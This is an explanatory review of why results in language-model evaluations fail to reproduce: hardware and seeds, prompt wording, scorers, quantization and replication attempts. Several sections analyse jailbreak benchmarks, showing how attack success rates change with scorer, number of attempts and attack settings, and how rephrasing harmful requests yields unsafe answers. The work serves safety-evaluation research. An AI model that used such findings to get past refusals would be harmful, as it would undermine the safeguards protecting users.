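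Results can match completely when the kind of GPU stays the same. Xu and Chen tested another model, SmolLM3-3B, on an RTX 5090 in two of their studies. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, the parsed answers matched on all 799 test questions in both configurations. This comparison covers only the final answers, but they also compared tokens when a shutdown forced them onto a different RTX PRO 6000 partway through a study. They repeated 900 requests for each of three models and got identical tokens every time.

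For the untuned Qwen3-1.7B, the GPU changed from an RTX PRO 6000 to an RTX 5090 between the same two kinds of run. With reasoning turned off, the model gave the same answer on only 79.7% of the MMLU-Pro questions, and 92.2% were marked the same way, right or wrong. Xu and Chen think the GPU change may explain this but did not test it. The marking changed on the other 7.8%, about 62 questions, but accuracy rose only from 38.4% to 39.2%, a net gain of about 6, so about 34 answers must have changed from wrong to right and 28 from right to wrong (recomputed).

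That flip rate is more than ten times the safety flip rate in the batching studies, so a robustness study must keep the hardware the same across the conditions it compares. If a team tested a different prompt layout on each of these GPUs, 8% of labels might flip even if layout had no effect.

### Three kinds of seed

A seed that chooses prompts does not affect the model. Changing it draws a new sample of prompts from the benchmark, so the statistics for new prompts in the previous section apply.

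The sampling seed matters when the temperature is above zero. If a model refuses a request 90% of the time, two independently sampled answers will have different labels 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), even if nothing else changes. A study that samples one answer per condition therefore needs a control in which only the sampling seed changes. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Larsen (2026) in which safety decisions changed on about a quarter of prompts, on average, across sampling seeds and temperatures. This figure combines the effects of seed and temperature, but it is far above the flip rates of around 0.6% in the batching studies.

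Fixing the sampling seed doesn't guarantee the same answers on another GPU. In Xu and Chen's two-GPU comparison, token sequences differed for about 67% of requests under sampling with fixed seeds, compared with 58% under greedy decoding. In Yuan and colleagues' example, the probability of the token "know" is 0.4975 in the first run and 0.4664 in the second. If the seed produces the number 0.48 in both runs, and the software picks "know" when the number is below that token's probability, it picks "know" in the first run and another token in the second.

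A training seed affects the weights themselves. Developers pretrain a model on a large body of text, then post-train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Chang and colleagues tested whether repeating this process would produce a model with the same weaknesses.

The researchers started with published models of about 1 billion parameters, pretrained on 25 data recipes (collections of training text). Each recipe had three models that differed only in their pretraining seed, which set both the starting weights and the order of the data. The researchers gave each model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, producing 150 models. They then sampled 20 responses from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreaks and calculated how often each model failed to refuse each jailbreak.

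Two models are vulnerable to the same jailbreaks if these rates rise and fall together across prompts. Chang and colleagues measured this by correlating the rates and correcting for sampling noise with Spearman's formula from the previous section.

| What the two models have in common | Average over 25 recipes | Main recipe |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run, with different post-training seeds | 0.984 | 0.985 |
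| The same pretraining seed, but separate runs | not tested | 0.844 |
| The same data recipe, with different pretraining seeds | 0.811 | 0.814 |
| Neither the recipe nor the pretraining run | 0.779 | not applicable |

Repeating the safety training hardly changed which jailbreaks worked, but repeating the pretraining changed this almost as much as using different data did. One model's jailbreak success rates account for 97% of the variation in another's when both come from the same pretraining run, and 66% when they share only a recipe (recomputed by squaring the correlations).

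Reusing the pretraining seed raised the correlation between models only slightly. The researchers pretrained one model twice more from its original seed, with identical starting weights and data order. The original and the two new versions had an average correlation of 0.844, compared with 0.814 for different seeds. The two new runs shared the same hardware and software, but their correlation with each other was still only 0.851. This is consistent with rounding differences during training, which can grow because each update builds on the last.

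The result probably doesn't depend on the automated scorer, although that scorer missed many refusals. Its average non-refusal rate was 53%, which an audit lowered to 28%. When two of the researchers labelled responses from four models by hand, pairs from the same pretraining run still agreed more closely than pairs from different runs. The gap also appeared at 150 and 300 million parameters, but the main open question is whether it holds above 1 billion, the largest size the team tested.

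When two studies download the same weights, training randomness can't explain a disagreement between them, because both tested the result of a single training run. Sharing that run also limits what their agreement shows. If both find that Qwen 2.5 1.5B flips more often on safety prompts, they have confirmed it only for that run. A second run with the same data and training method might produce a model that flips on different prompts, or less often.

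### Whether a shared name means a shared model

The same name can refer to models that perform very differently. "Qwen3 1.7B" could mean either the untuned Qwen3-1.7B or the version tuned on ageing data, but Xu and Chen found that the tuned version scored 41 points higher on questions about ageing and 63 points lower on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Even a full name may not identify the files a team used. The batching studies, for instance, list copies of Llama 3.2 1B from two publishers.

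Two teams could also download the same files and still test models with different output weights. A language model usually has one table that converts input tokens into numbers and another that converts its final numbers into logits, but some models use a single table for both. The ageing model's configuration file indicates that it uses a single table, but its weights include a separate output table. Earlier versions of vLLM followed the configuration and discarded the output table without warning, while the version Xu and Chen used loads it.

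Two studies may also run the same model at different precisions. Teams often quantize a model, storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory. Kadadekar reports that quantization had much larger effects than batching in related studies on the same serving stack. If one team ran the full-precision weights and another ran a quantized copy under the same name, the difference between their results could come from quantization.

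When a company hosts the model, the researcher usually can't inspect the weights. Requests for the same model name may go to several providers with different settings, or the company may switch the name to a new version. Xu and Chen cite studies by Gao and colleagues (2025) and Stenstrom and colleagues (2026) as evidence that a hosted service doesn't always match the model identifier it advertises.

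Timoneda and Vallejo Vera describe experiments by Barrie, Palmer and Spirling (2024), who repeated the same labelling tasks with the same models over several months. The labels varied enough to affect later statistical results and their significance. An open Llama model run on the researchers' own computer varied less than the human coders, while the other models varied more. Silent updates to the hosted weights would produce this pattern, but so could changes in the provider's hardware or in the other requests in each batch.

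Chang and colleagues' data suggest a way to check a model's identity from its behaviour. Using 50 randomly chosen jailbreaks, they could pick out another copy from the same pretraining run among 75 candidates 98% of the time. The copies differed in their post-training seed, so the method works despite small changes to the weights. But it needs a reliable copy to compare against, and they did not test it on quantized models or on models with different safety training.

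### Which findings survive

Averages over many prompts are much steadier than individual labels. Suppose a share f of labels differs between two GPUs, and each change is independent and equally likely to go either way. The average over n prompts will then typically shift by

√(f/n)

For the untuned Qwen3-1.7B, with 7.8% of labels changing on 799 questions, this gives 1.0 percentage point, close to the 0.8-point change in its accuracy. A 5-point difference between two models on a test of this size should therefore remain after a change of GPU, but a 1-point difference may not. On a test with 30 prompts, even a 5-point difference could easily reverse.

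A new GPU changes which near-tied prompts flip, but the number of near ties may stay about the same, so the overall flip rate can too. Fewer than half of Kadadekar's 55 cases flipped again on the H100, yet the three shared models had similar overall safety flip rates on the laptop and the RTX PRO 6000. The safety-to-capability ratio is less likely to hold because it is based on a handful of capability flips. The direction of the flips is also less likely to hold, since it reversed between the two batching studies.

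Rankings of models or methods stay the same if the gaps are large enough, but how large depends on what changes. Chang and colleagues compared 91 templates for wrapping a harmful request in a jailbreak. When one template beat another by 10 to 20 points on one model, changing the post-training seed reversed their order in only 2.2% of cases, while changing the pretraining seed reversed it in 25.3%. The best template overall stayed the best in 67% of pairs with a new post-training seed and in 27% with a new pretraining seed.

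Claims about training methods or data apply to more than one set of weights, so they have to hold up in a new pretraining run. When Chang and colleagues compared two data recipes using one model from each, 23.4% of comparisons ranked the recipes in the opposite order from the averages over all six models per recipe. Estimating a recipe's average non-refusal rate from a single model gave a standard error of 3.4 points, and using three pretraining runs reduced this to 2.0 points. The seven-model batching study tested most training methods on a single model, so it had the same weakness.

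## Experiments that change the prompts or the scorer

The two batching studies also differed in their prompts and in how they scored some answers. A new prompt format or scoring rule can change a model's score by 40 points or more, whereas accuracy changed by at most 1 percentage point when Xu and Chen moved a model between two GPUs.

### Rewording the same request

In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) varied only the wording of the prompts. They put 370 harmful requests into five forms: the original English, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of the two languages and an indirect question. They gave the same texts to five models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek at temperature zero, and a Claude model judged whether each answer gave usable harmful help. The judge's labels agreed well with a person's on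 185 answers (a kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

The average over the five models changed little, with 8% to 13% of answers unsafe in each form. But depending on the model, 5% to 13% of requests got a safe answer in the original form and an unsafe answer in at least one other. Other requests changed in the opposite direction, which kept the averages similar.

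Asking more times would by itself produce some new unsafe answers, so as a control the researchers also sent the original wording five times to two of the models. No request went from safe to unsafe, although 98% of DeepSeek-V3's repeated answers differed in wording. The control did not include Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model with the largest effect. The instability may not be specific to safety, since rewording 250 harmless prompts led the models to refuse 6% to 18% of them after answering the original versions.

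Rewording can also change which model looks safest. DeepSeek-V3 gave the most unsafe answers to the original requests (18.9%) but the second fewest to the indirect questions (6.8%). Two teams could therefore test DeepSeek-V3 on the same 370 requests with the same scorer and still differ by 12 points. Matching two studies on prompts requires comparing the exact text each model received, because the studies may word the same benchmark item differently.

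### When a ranking must name its prompt setting

Li and Ni tested how often such changes reverse the order of two models. They compared 15 open models on ARC-Easy and 11 of them on three other benchmarks, combining four wordings of the instructions with four orders of the answer options. They ran all 16 combinations twice, once with no worked examples in the prompt and once with two. They counted the order of two models as settled only if the same model was ahead in both settings, by more than chance could explain after allowing for the number of comparisons.

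Of 270 pairs of models, 221 had a settled ranking, 33 remained undecided and 16 reversed between the two settings. Averaging the two settings would have produced a single winner for 15 of the 16 reversed pairs. The settled rankings mostly held when the wording changed. Li and Ni wrote four new wordings for ARC-Easy after fixing their verdicts, and only 1 of 93 rankings reversed. Anyone claiming that one model beats another can therefore leave out the exact wording if the lead holds on average over several wordings, but has to state the number of worked examples unless the lead holds both with and without them.

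Llama 3.2 3B, one of the shared models in the batching case, is involved in 15 of the 16 reversals. Placing two worked examples before each ARC-Easy question cut its average accuracy from 88.5% to 67.7%, and the loss ranged from 10 to 51 points depending on the instructions. There was no such loss when the same examples were formatted as earlier turns of a conversation. Two teams could therefore report two-shot accuracies for this model that differ by 20 points because they laid out the examples differently.

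A comparison therefore needs the same prompt configurations for every model. Li and Ni compared each model with itself, using half of the configurations on each side, so any winner was false. Averaging the two settings produced a false winner in 18.7% of these comparisons, and the stricter rule did so in 3.6%. Adding more questions would not remove this bias, because it comes from the prompts.

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) reports the same problem for scores computed from a model's internal activations to detect whether the model recognises a test. In every model family measured, the correlation between this score and model size was positive with some prompt framings and negative with others. The paper recommends averaging over prompts, because adding test items does not reduce the disagreement between framings.

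### How much sensitivity comes from the scorer

Some apparent sensitivity to prompts comes from a scorer failing on unfamiliar answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. They first scored multiple-choice questions with a common method that compares the probabilities a model assigns to the options. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge under this method ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a second language model judged Gemma's written answers instead, the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

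Rankings also became steadier. For four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. The gain was smaller on GPQA, a harder set of science questions, where the correlation rose from 0.15 to 0.50. A model judge isn't always necessary. On the MATH benchmark, a fixed rule that recognises equivalent expressions was almost exactly as consistent as the judge.

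Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity is an artifact of scoring. That seems right for average accuracy, although their multiple-choice comparison changes how the model answers as well as how the scorer reads the answer. The conclusion is less reassuring about flip rates, because a stable average can contain many flips, as in the experiment on harmful requests. When people marked the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates, correctness changed at least once on 27% of the questions.

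The choice between scoring probabilities and scoring written answers can also reverse a ranking. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, Gemma-4 led Qwen3.6 by 27 points when scored by probabilities (86.6% to 59.2%) but trailed it by 40 when scored by written answers (45.7% to 85.9%; differences recomputed). The same audit found that asking for worked reasoning or adding examples changed a model's score by up to 40 points, with a median of 7 across ten models. Its scorer read only the last line of each answer, so some of that change may reflect where the model put its answer.

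A badly matched scoring method can make a capable model appear to be guessing. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a model logged as Qwen3-14B scored between 75% and 77% on the same MMLU questions in three configurations and 21% in a fourth. Guessing among the four options would give about 25%. The fourth configuration compared the probabilities of the answer letters at the very start of the model's chat reply, although the reply need not begin with an answer letter.

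Scoring written answers can introduce errors too. *Inference for Reasoning Models* also scored one saved set of responses using three different rules for extracting the final answer, and the score ranged from 54.6% to 90.4%. Such rules can favour one model over another. The scorer in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) took the last option mentioned in a response as the answer. When a model answered and then explained why the other options were wrong, the scorer recorded an option from the explanation instead. This gave a terser, fine-tuned model a false gain of 29.8 points, which the researchers later withdrew.

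A model judge handles varied wording better, but it needs its own prompt. *JudgeSense* (2026) points out that a judge may remove sensitivity to a benchmark's prompts but add sensitivity to the judge's instructions, which researchers then have to measure. Labels also vary between judges. When Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rescore 250 answers, its labels for unsafe help differed from Claude's on 4.8% of them. That is about eight times the safety flip rate in the batching studies, so two studies of such rare flips should use the same judge.

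### Scorer errors that depend on the condition

Within a single study, the scorer usually stays the same, so one might expect its errors to cancel. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, work out when they do. If r is the true refusal rate, s the share of refusals that the scorer recognises and c the share of other answers that it labels correctly, then

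measured refusal rate = s × r + (1 − c) × (1 − r)

If s and c are the same in both conditions, the measured change is the true change multiplied by (s + c − 1). A scorer that does better than chance can then shrink an effect but cannot create or reverse one.

Suppose a model refuses 60% of requests both before and after quantization, but words its refusals differently afterwards. If the scorer detects 90% of refusals before quantization and 80% after, and never counts another answer as a refusal, the measured refusal rate falls from 54% to 48% even though the model refuses just as often.

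This reasoning applies to average rates but not to flip rates. Suppose a model refuses the same 1,000 requests in both conditions, with new wording each time, and the scorer misses a random 10% of refusals in each. The measured refusal rate is 90% both times, but about 180 labels (2 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 1,000) flip because the scorer misses different refusals. The batching studies measured flips, so a scorer that is equally inaccurate in both conditions could still have produced many of them.

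Abbas and colleagues tested eight models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters in 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions. Their first refusal detector searched the first 200 characters of each answer for set phrases. It detected only 33% of the refusals that two human annotators had labelled, in a sample deliberately weighted towards difficult cases. It missed some refusals because they contained curly apostrophes, which had also produced false flips in the three-model batching study. Handling apostrophes correctly and searching the whole answer raised the detection rate to 80%.

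With the corrected detector, measured refusals fell 4.7 points at 4 bits. After combining its labels with the human ones, the researchers estimated that refusals fell 3.6 points and harmful answers rose only 2.6 points. Some of the missing refusals were scorer errors, and others had become harmless answers.

The estimate of 2.6 points is less certain than it looks. It groups answers by their automatic labels and assumes that the share of harmful answers within each group is the same at every precision. If that share were 2.6 points lower at 4 bits, the estimated rise would disappear. The 51 relevant human labels can't test this assumption, because they are compatible with a difference anywhere from −23 to +31 points. The annotators also agreed only moderately before resolving disagreements, with a kappa of 0.38.

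Multiple-choice scoring caused larger discrepancies. The table shows the effect of 4-bit quantization on SmolLM2 1.7B, measured on 2,000 questions, each with a correct answer and an invented one.

| Scoring rule | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probability of each answer's text, averaged per token on a log scale | +9.8 points |
| Probability of each answer's text, summed on a log scale | +0.8 points (not significant) |
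| Probability of the letter A or B, original order | −13.6 points |
| Probability of the letter A or B, averaged over both orders | −7.3 points |

Some small models choose letters mainly by position. The smallest SmolLM2 scored 97.5% when the correct answer came first and 0.5% when it came second. Quantization changed these preferences in all eight models, so a change in preference can look like a gain or loss of knowledge in a letter-based score. The two kinds of scoring still disagreed when the researchers averaged over every rotation of the options, so position preferences don't fully explain the disagreement.

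At 8 bits, rearranging which questions shared a batch changed 0.8% to 6.4% of a model's choices, compared with at most 0.6% at 16 bits. In each of six models, rearranging the batches at 8 bits changed between 57% and 119% as many choices as quantizing the model did. Two teams running the same 8-bit model could therefore get different answers to individual questions just by ordering them differently. Averages were more stable. For example, SmolLM2 1.7B's refusal rate was 9.2 percentage points higher at 8 bits than at 16 bits with one prompt order, and 10.0 points higher with another.

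### The same attacks under three scorers

Scoring methods differ most on answers that are neither refusals nor helpful. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B, with 50 harmful requests per model. They scored the results with phrase matching, a trained classifier and a larger Qwen3 model that rated how specific and convincing each answer was. The table gives the number of successes for three of the attacks, labelled A to C.

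| Attack | Phrase matching | Trained classifier | Qwen3 evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 144 of 150 (96.0%) | 94 of 150 (62.7%) | 4 of 150 (2.7%) |
| B | 99 of 150 (66.0%) | 0 of 150 (0%) | 56 of 150 (37.3%) |
| C | 93 of 150 (62.0%) | 10 of 150 (6.7%) | 79 of 150 (52.7%) |

Attack A ranks first of the eight attacks by phrase matching, which scores it as succeeding almost every time, and last by the Qwen3 evaluator, which scores it as hardly ever succeeding. Phrase matching counts any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success, and in a review of 50 answers from Vicuna, 31 only restated the request.

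The 2.7% may be wrong, since Nguyen and colleagues did not systematically check the Qwen3 evaluator against human labels. The classifier counts far more successes than the evaluator for attack A and far fewer for attack B, so neither scorer is consistently stricter. The procedures also chose differently among several answers to the same request, which may explain part of the gap.

### More attempts and the best configuration

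A success rate also depends on how many attempts each request gets. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

Nguyen and colleagues sent the 50 requests to Llama 2 without any attack. With one answer per request, none of the three scorers counted a success. With 100 sampled answers per request, phrase matching counted 50 successes, the classifier 40 and the Qwen3 evaluator 25. If all requests were equally difficult, a success rate of 0.7% per answer would be enough to succeed on 25 of the 50 (recomputed).

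Scorer errors accumulate in the same way. A scorer that wrongly marks 1% of answers as successes would report a 63% success rate over 100 attempts for a model that never complied (recomputed). An informal reading of the Llama 2 answers found a success rate of about 42%, so errors probably don't account for most of the 50% the evaluator reported.

Changing the number of answers allowed per request can reverse the ranking of two attacks. On Vicuna, attack B scored 32% with one answer per request, while attack D scored 64% with up to 25. When both had at most five answers, B scored 66% and D scored 16%. Attack D also went from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not be the only cause. Nobody repeated the experiment to see how much the scores vary by chance.

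Many attacks also have adjustable settings, and papers often report the setting that worked best. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) tried one attack with 36 settings on three models, using 100 requests.

| Model | Best setting | Average over settings | Requests that succeeded under at least one setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 81% | 15.9% | 100% |
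| Qwen3 0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 2.7% | 43% |

From the same data on Mistral 7B, three teams could report an attack's success rate as 81% (the best setting), 16% (the average across settings) or 100% (success under at least one setting). For a second attack, with nine settings, the same three measures were closer together, at 69%, 39.7% and 88%.

Maple and colleagues recommend reporting all three figures, but the average and the last column depend on which settings the researchers include. On Mistral 7B, 15 of the 36 settings never succeeded, and leaving them out would raise the average from 15.9% to 27.3% (recomputed). The last column can rise but never fall as researchers add settings, partly because each one is another attempt. Repeating one setting 36 times would show how much of the growth comes from the extra attempts alone.

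The same choice of what to count arises in ordinary robustness studies. In the seven-model batching study, 0.63% of the shared models' safety comparisons flipped, but each prompt had five chances to flip. If a prompt counted as unstable when it flipped at any batch size, between 12 and 44 of the 1,404 prompt-model pairs would be unstable, or 0.9% to 3.1% (recomputed). A second study that reported its results this way would seem to have a higher flip rate even if every answer were the same.

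### Overlapping prompts and saved answers

Two studies can share a model and a benchmark but use different sets of prompts and different scorers. In this fictitious example, two teams test whether layout changes model D's refusals. Each team uses 500 requests, 100 of which appear in both studies. The first team scores answers by phrase matching, and the second uses a model judge. The middle column shows the first team's saved answers rescored by the second team's judge.

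| Requests | First study, phrase matching | First study, rescored | Second study, model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 used by both teams | 6 flips | 2 flips | 2 flips |
| 400 used by one team only | 24 flips | 14 flips | 2 flips |
| All 500 | 30 flips (6.0%) | 16 flips (3.2%) | 4 flips (0.8%) |

The published flip rates for model D differ by 5.2 points. Rescoring the existing outputs removes 2.8 of those points, and the other 2.4 come entirely from requests that only one team used. A reader who matched the studies on the model and the scorer but had no list of requests would still see a fourfold difference in D's flip rate and might attribute it to the hardware.

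Even with the list, the 100 common requests give weak evidence of agreement, because two flips in 100 are compatible with a true flip rate from 0.2% to 7%. To get stronger evidence, each team would have to run the other's 400 remaining requests in both layouts, for a total of 1,600 new answers.

Rescoring saved answers takes fewer resources than running new prompts, and it remains possible after a company has withdrawn the model. It requires the full text of the answers, since a saved label such as "refused" can't be scored again. For multiple-choice tests based on probabilities, Abbas and colleagues advise saving the raw score of every option, because another rule can't be applied to the chosen option alone. Nguyen and colleagues note that rescoring can't fix an experiment that stopped at the first answer scored as a success, because the original scorer influenced which answers were generated.

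A common scorer can also give both studies the same error, so someone should check a sample of its labels by hand. This would be a small job for the shared models in the seven-model study, because their 58 flips in the main sweep involve at most 116 answers. Reading them would identify the false flips, as the manual review did for the first study. Finding flips that the scorer missed would also require reading pairs of answers whose text changed but whose label did not.

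## Attempts to repeat published findings

Researchers who repeat a published experiment can rarely change one thing at a time. The model's developer may have replaced the original version, the paper may leave out the exact prompts, and the new team may prefer its own tasks. If the researchers get a different result, there tend to be several possible explanations. Even a matching result can mislead, because the new team may have copied a mistake from the original study.

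### Repeats that failed

In June 2024, Vaugrante and colleagues tried to repeat five published claims about how prompts affect reasoning, including the one about Re-Reading discussed earlier. They hand-picked 150 valid tasks from each of five benchmarks and gave all 750 to six models, with and without each change to the prompt. They counted a claim as replicated if accuracy changed significantly.

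| Change to the prompt | Original report | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Add "Let's think step by step" | Accuracy up 35.9% on average over 17 models | No average change |
| Tell the model that it is an expert | Better answers 48.5% of the time | Accuracy up 1%, not significant |
| Describe the user as very uneducated | Less accurate answers than for a very educated user | Accuracy 0.1% higher than for a very educated user, not significant |
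| Add an emotional phrase | Relative improvement of 115% | Accuracy up 1%, not significant |
| State the task twice (Re-Reading) | Accuracy up 2.7% on average on two GPT models | Significant gain on the two Llama 3 models only |

Most of the six models had not been tested in the studies that made these claims. GPT-3.5 had been tested in the Re-Reading study and probably in the study of emotional phrases, which used ChatGPT.

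The result for emotional phrases barely counts as a failed replication. The 115% came from a study that emphasised its best-performing phrases. When Vaugrante and colleagues averaged the original results over all the phrases, the improvement shrank to 2.6%, close to the 1% they found themselves. The two sets of data roughly agree, and the 115% figure is wrong for both. The expert prompt is also a poor test of replication, because the original team judged the overall quality of answers and the new team measured only accuracy.

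The null result for step-by-step reasoning is more surprising. By 2024, many models already worked through problems in steps unprompted, so the added phrase may have changed little. This explains at most part of the result, because the phrase didn't help GPT-3.5 either, and that model often answers without such steps. The phrase also lengthened GPT-4o's answers from 531 to 931 characters on average, with almost no effect on accuracy. Both the tasks and the models had changed, so the repeat can't establish whether the originally reported gains were wrong or held only for older models and other tasks.

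The team hypothesized that the improvements would not replicate, which is easy to confirm with a small study. With 750 tasks and an accuracy near 80%, a comparison of two accuracies has only about 26% power to detect a gain of 2.7 points (recomputed). A non-significant result on GPT-3.5 is therefore weak evidence against Re-Reading.

Angermeir and colleagues tried to repeat published findings using the same tasks, code and model name. They started with 85 papers from two software-engineering conferences held in 2024. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models, and 18 of the 69 seemed to come with complete code and data. When the team tried to rerun the 18, only five were complete enough to run. They fully reproduced none of the five, partly reproduced two and could not reproduce three.

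The 13 papers that dropped out are evidence of how researchers archive their code, not of whether their findings were true. The results for the other five have several possible explanations. The models may have changed, since OpenAI promises that a fixed version stays stable, but Angermeir and colleagues note that nobody has shown how far this holds. The software may also have differed, because they had to choose suitable versions themselves when a paper did not list its dependencies.

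Their criterion can also fail a sound study. They ran each experiment several times and considered reproduction likely if the published value lay within the middle 95% of the new results. This interval can never be wider than the range of the new results. If the published value and k new ones all come from the same distribution, the published value is equally likely to take any place in the order, so it falls outside the range with probability

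2/(k + 1)

Even if nothing has changed, a new run has a one in three chance of falling outside the range of five earlier runs, and it takes 39 earlier runs to bring that chance down to 5%. If full reproduction requires 20 independent values to fall inside accurate 95% intervals, a study repeated with nothing changed would pass only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰, recomputed). Zero successes in five attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 45% (recomputed).

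Published attack success rates are hard to repeat for similar reasons. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) applied published attacks to eight open models in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* and could not reproduce some of the reported rates. They point out that papers define success differently. Some count any answer that isn't an explicit refusal, some require a real attempt to respond, and others require an answer that fulfils the harmful aim. Scoring methods vary even when definitions match, as the previous section showed. The original models may also have been more vulnerable than newer ones, and an attack tuned to one model may not work on others.

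The original rate could be correct under any of these explanations. If the definitions or scoring differed, the two teams measured different things, and if the models differed, there is a composition effect. Separating these causes would require running the attacks on the original models with the original scorers. Fang, Zheng and colleagues (*Jailbreak Foundry*, 2026) matched the original settings as far as they could for 30 published attacks. Their rates averaged 0.26 points above the reported ones, with a mean absolute gap of 5.7 points. However, they reworked only attacks that fell far short of the reported rates, which raises the average.

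### A repeat with no shared model

A team trying to repeat a finding sometimes can't use the original model. Lindsey (2026) reported that two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, could sometimes detect changes to their own internal activity. He added a pattern of numbers representing a concept to the model's activations, then asked whether the model detected an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model immediately reported an injected thought, named the right concept and stayed coherent. About 20% of trials succeeded at the best setting.

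An independent researcher later tried the test on Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open models, and got no successes in 400 trials. Bad luck is unlikely to explain this, because the researcher ran 20 trials for each combination of concept, strength and wording. A combination with a true success rate of 20% would produce no successes only about 1% of the time (0.8²⁰, recomputed).

The difference between the models is a much more likely explanation. Opus may have an ability that Llama lacks, in which case both results are correct. The repeat also used 8-bit weights, different software for changing the activations and only two concepts, any of which could have hidden the effect. The repeat's result counts against the claim that every large chat model has this ability, but it gives almost no information about Opus. Because the two studies share no models, their results can't be compared on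 the same model, and the whole gap could come from which models each study tested. Nobody outside Anthropic can settle the question directly, because the test requires access to Opus's activations and its weights are not public.

### A repeat that agreed

In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) repeated a study by Takemoto with almost no changes, and the two studies had a model in common. Takemoto had asked language models what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. Each prompt described two outcomes, labelled Case 1 and Case 2, which spared different groups, such as elderly people or young people. Takemoto used the models' choices to estimate how strongly each model preferred to spare one group over another.

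Oh and Demberg generated 50,000 scenarios with Takemoto's code and used the same Llama 2 7B chat model and sampling settings. They called their estimated preferences "virtually identical" to the published ones, so the replication was successful by the usual standards.

Oh and Demberg then changed the labels to (A) and (B) but kept the same scenarios, and nearly every preference reversed. With these labels, the model almost always declined to choose or picked (B), regardless of what (B) described. If each group appears equally often under each label, always picking the same label should show no preference for any group. The results still showed strong preferences, so Oh and Demberg checked the code that generated the scenarios.

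The groups turned out to be unevenly distributed. Of 8,456 scenarios that compared ages, picking Case 1 spared the elderly in 6,385, or 76%. If a model ignores the content and picks Case 1 with probability q, then

share of choices that spare the elderly = 0.76q + 0.24(1 − q)

A model that always picks Case 1 therefore appears to favour the elderly by 76% to 24%, and one that always picks Case 2 appears to favour the young by the same margin. This explains why new labels could reverse the preferences, but it explains less of the original result. Under the original labels, the model picked Case 1 in 53% of its valid answers, which would spare the elderly only about 52% of the time (recomputed). The imbalance could have produced a large preference under those labels only if the model picked Case 1 much more often in some kinds of scenario than in others.

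Oh and Demberg corrected the code and tested more models. Some models showed almost no preference on many attributes. Larger models had more consistent preferences, but many of these differed from those Takemoto reported. Changing the labels still altered 53% of Llama 2 7B's answers and 20% of Llama 3.1 70B's.

The exact repeat ruled out a calculation error or chance as the explanation for Takemoto's Llama 2 result. It could not have revealed the uneven scenarios, because it used the same code that produced them.

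### Errors that both studies share

A little algebra shows why more data would not have helped. Suppose each study's estimate contains an error that both share and another of its own:

estimate₁ = truth + shared error + error₁

estimate₂ = truth + shared error + error₂

Subtracting one estimate from the other leaves error₁ − error₂. The shared error cancels, so agreement between the estimates gives no information about it. Even a hundred repeats with the same shared error would converge on the wrong value.

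Xu and Chen ran into such an error before they designed the experiments described earlier. An automated search for better prompts and settings to use with the model tuned on ageing data had appeared to improve its results, and the gain recurred on new questions. Later checks showed that the program had been sending the model the correct answer with every question, so repeating the experiment with the same program could not reveal the error.

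They then tested how often a replication would reproduce the distortion caused by a known fault. They inserted six faults from the earlier project, one at a time, into a working pipeline (the programs that send the questions and score the answers). For each fault, they measured how far it shifted the reported result on one set of questions and on a second set, which stood in for a replication. They counted the distortion as reproduced if both shifts were clearly larger than 5 points and in the same direction, and the difference between them was clearly less than 5 points.

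Of the 20 combinations of fault and model that they could evaluate, 9 met this standard, 4 failed it and 7 were inconclusive. One fault, for example, scored unreadable answers on one task as if the model had chosen A. This raised Qwen3-14B's measured accuracy by 23.7 points on the first set. The increase equals the share of questions for which the model's answer was unreadable and A was correct, so it will be similar in any similar set of questions. Xu and Chen say the design largely fixed the size of the distortion in 7 of the 9 combinations that met the standard. The other two are more informative. In one, a fault that replaced some correct answers in the answer key lowered Qwen3-14B's measured accuracy by 9.7 points on the first set and 9.0 on the second.

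Replication would not necessarily catch the other 11. A combination could fail the standard because the fault had little effect on one of the sets, and an inconclusive one may have had too little data. Even when a fault distorts two sets of questions differently, a real team sees only the distorted results and, without a clean version for comparison, may attribute the difference to chance.

Replication can also confirm a real gain that researchers have misunderstood. An automated search for better prompts raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on questions about ageing by 34 points, from 20.3% to 54.0% in one run and 54.5% in another. On a separate set of questions, the gains were 30 and 32 points. But giving the same answer every time would have scored 53.9%. On questions about whether a person would survive for ten years, the new prompts led the model to answer "Yes" at least 94% of the time. Comparing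 the result with the score for a fixed answer shows that the gain could come from repeating one answer, which another replication would not reveal.

Such checks are sometimes wrong too. Xu and Chen ran theirs on seven pipelines with no inserted fault, and one check, which inspects the inputs, raised an alarm on all seven.

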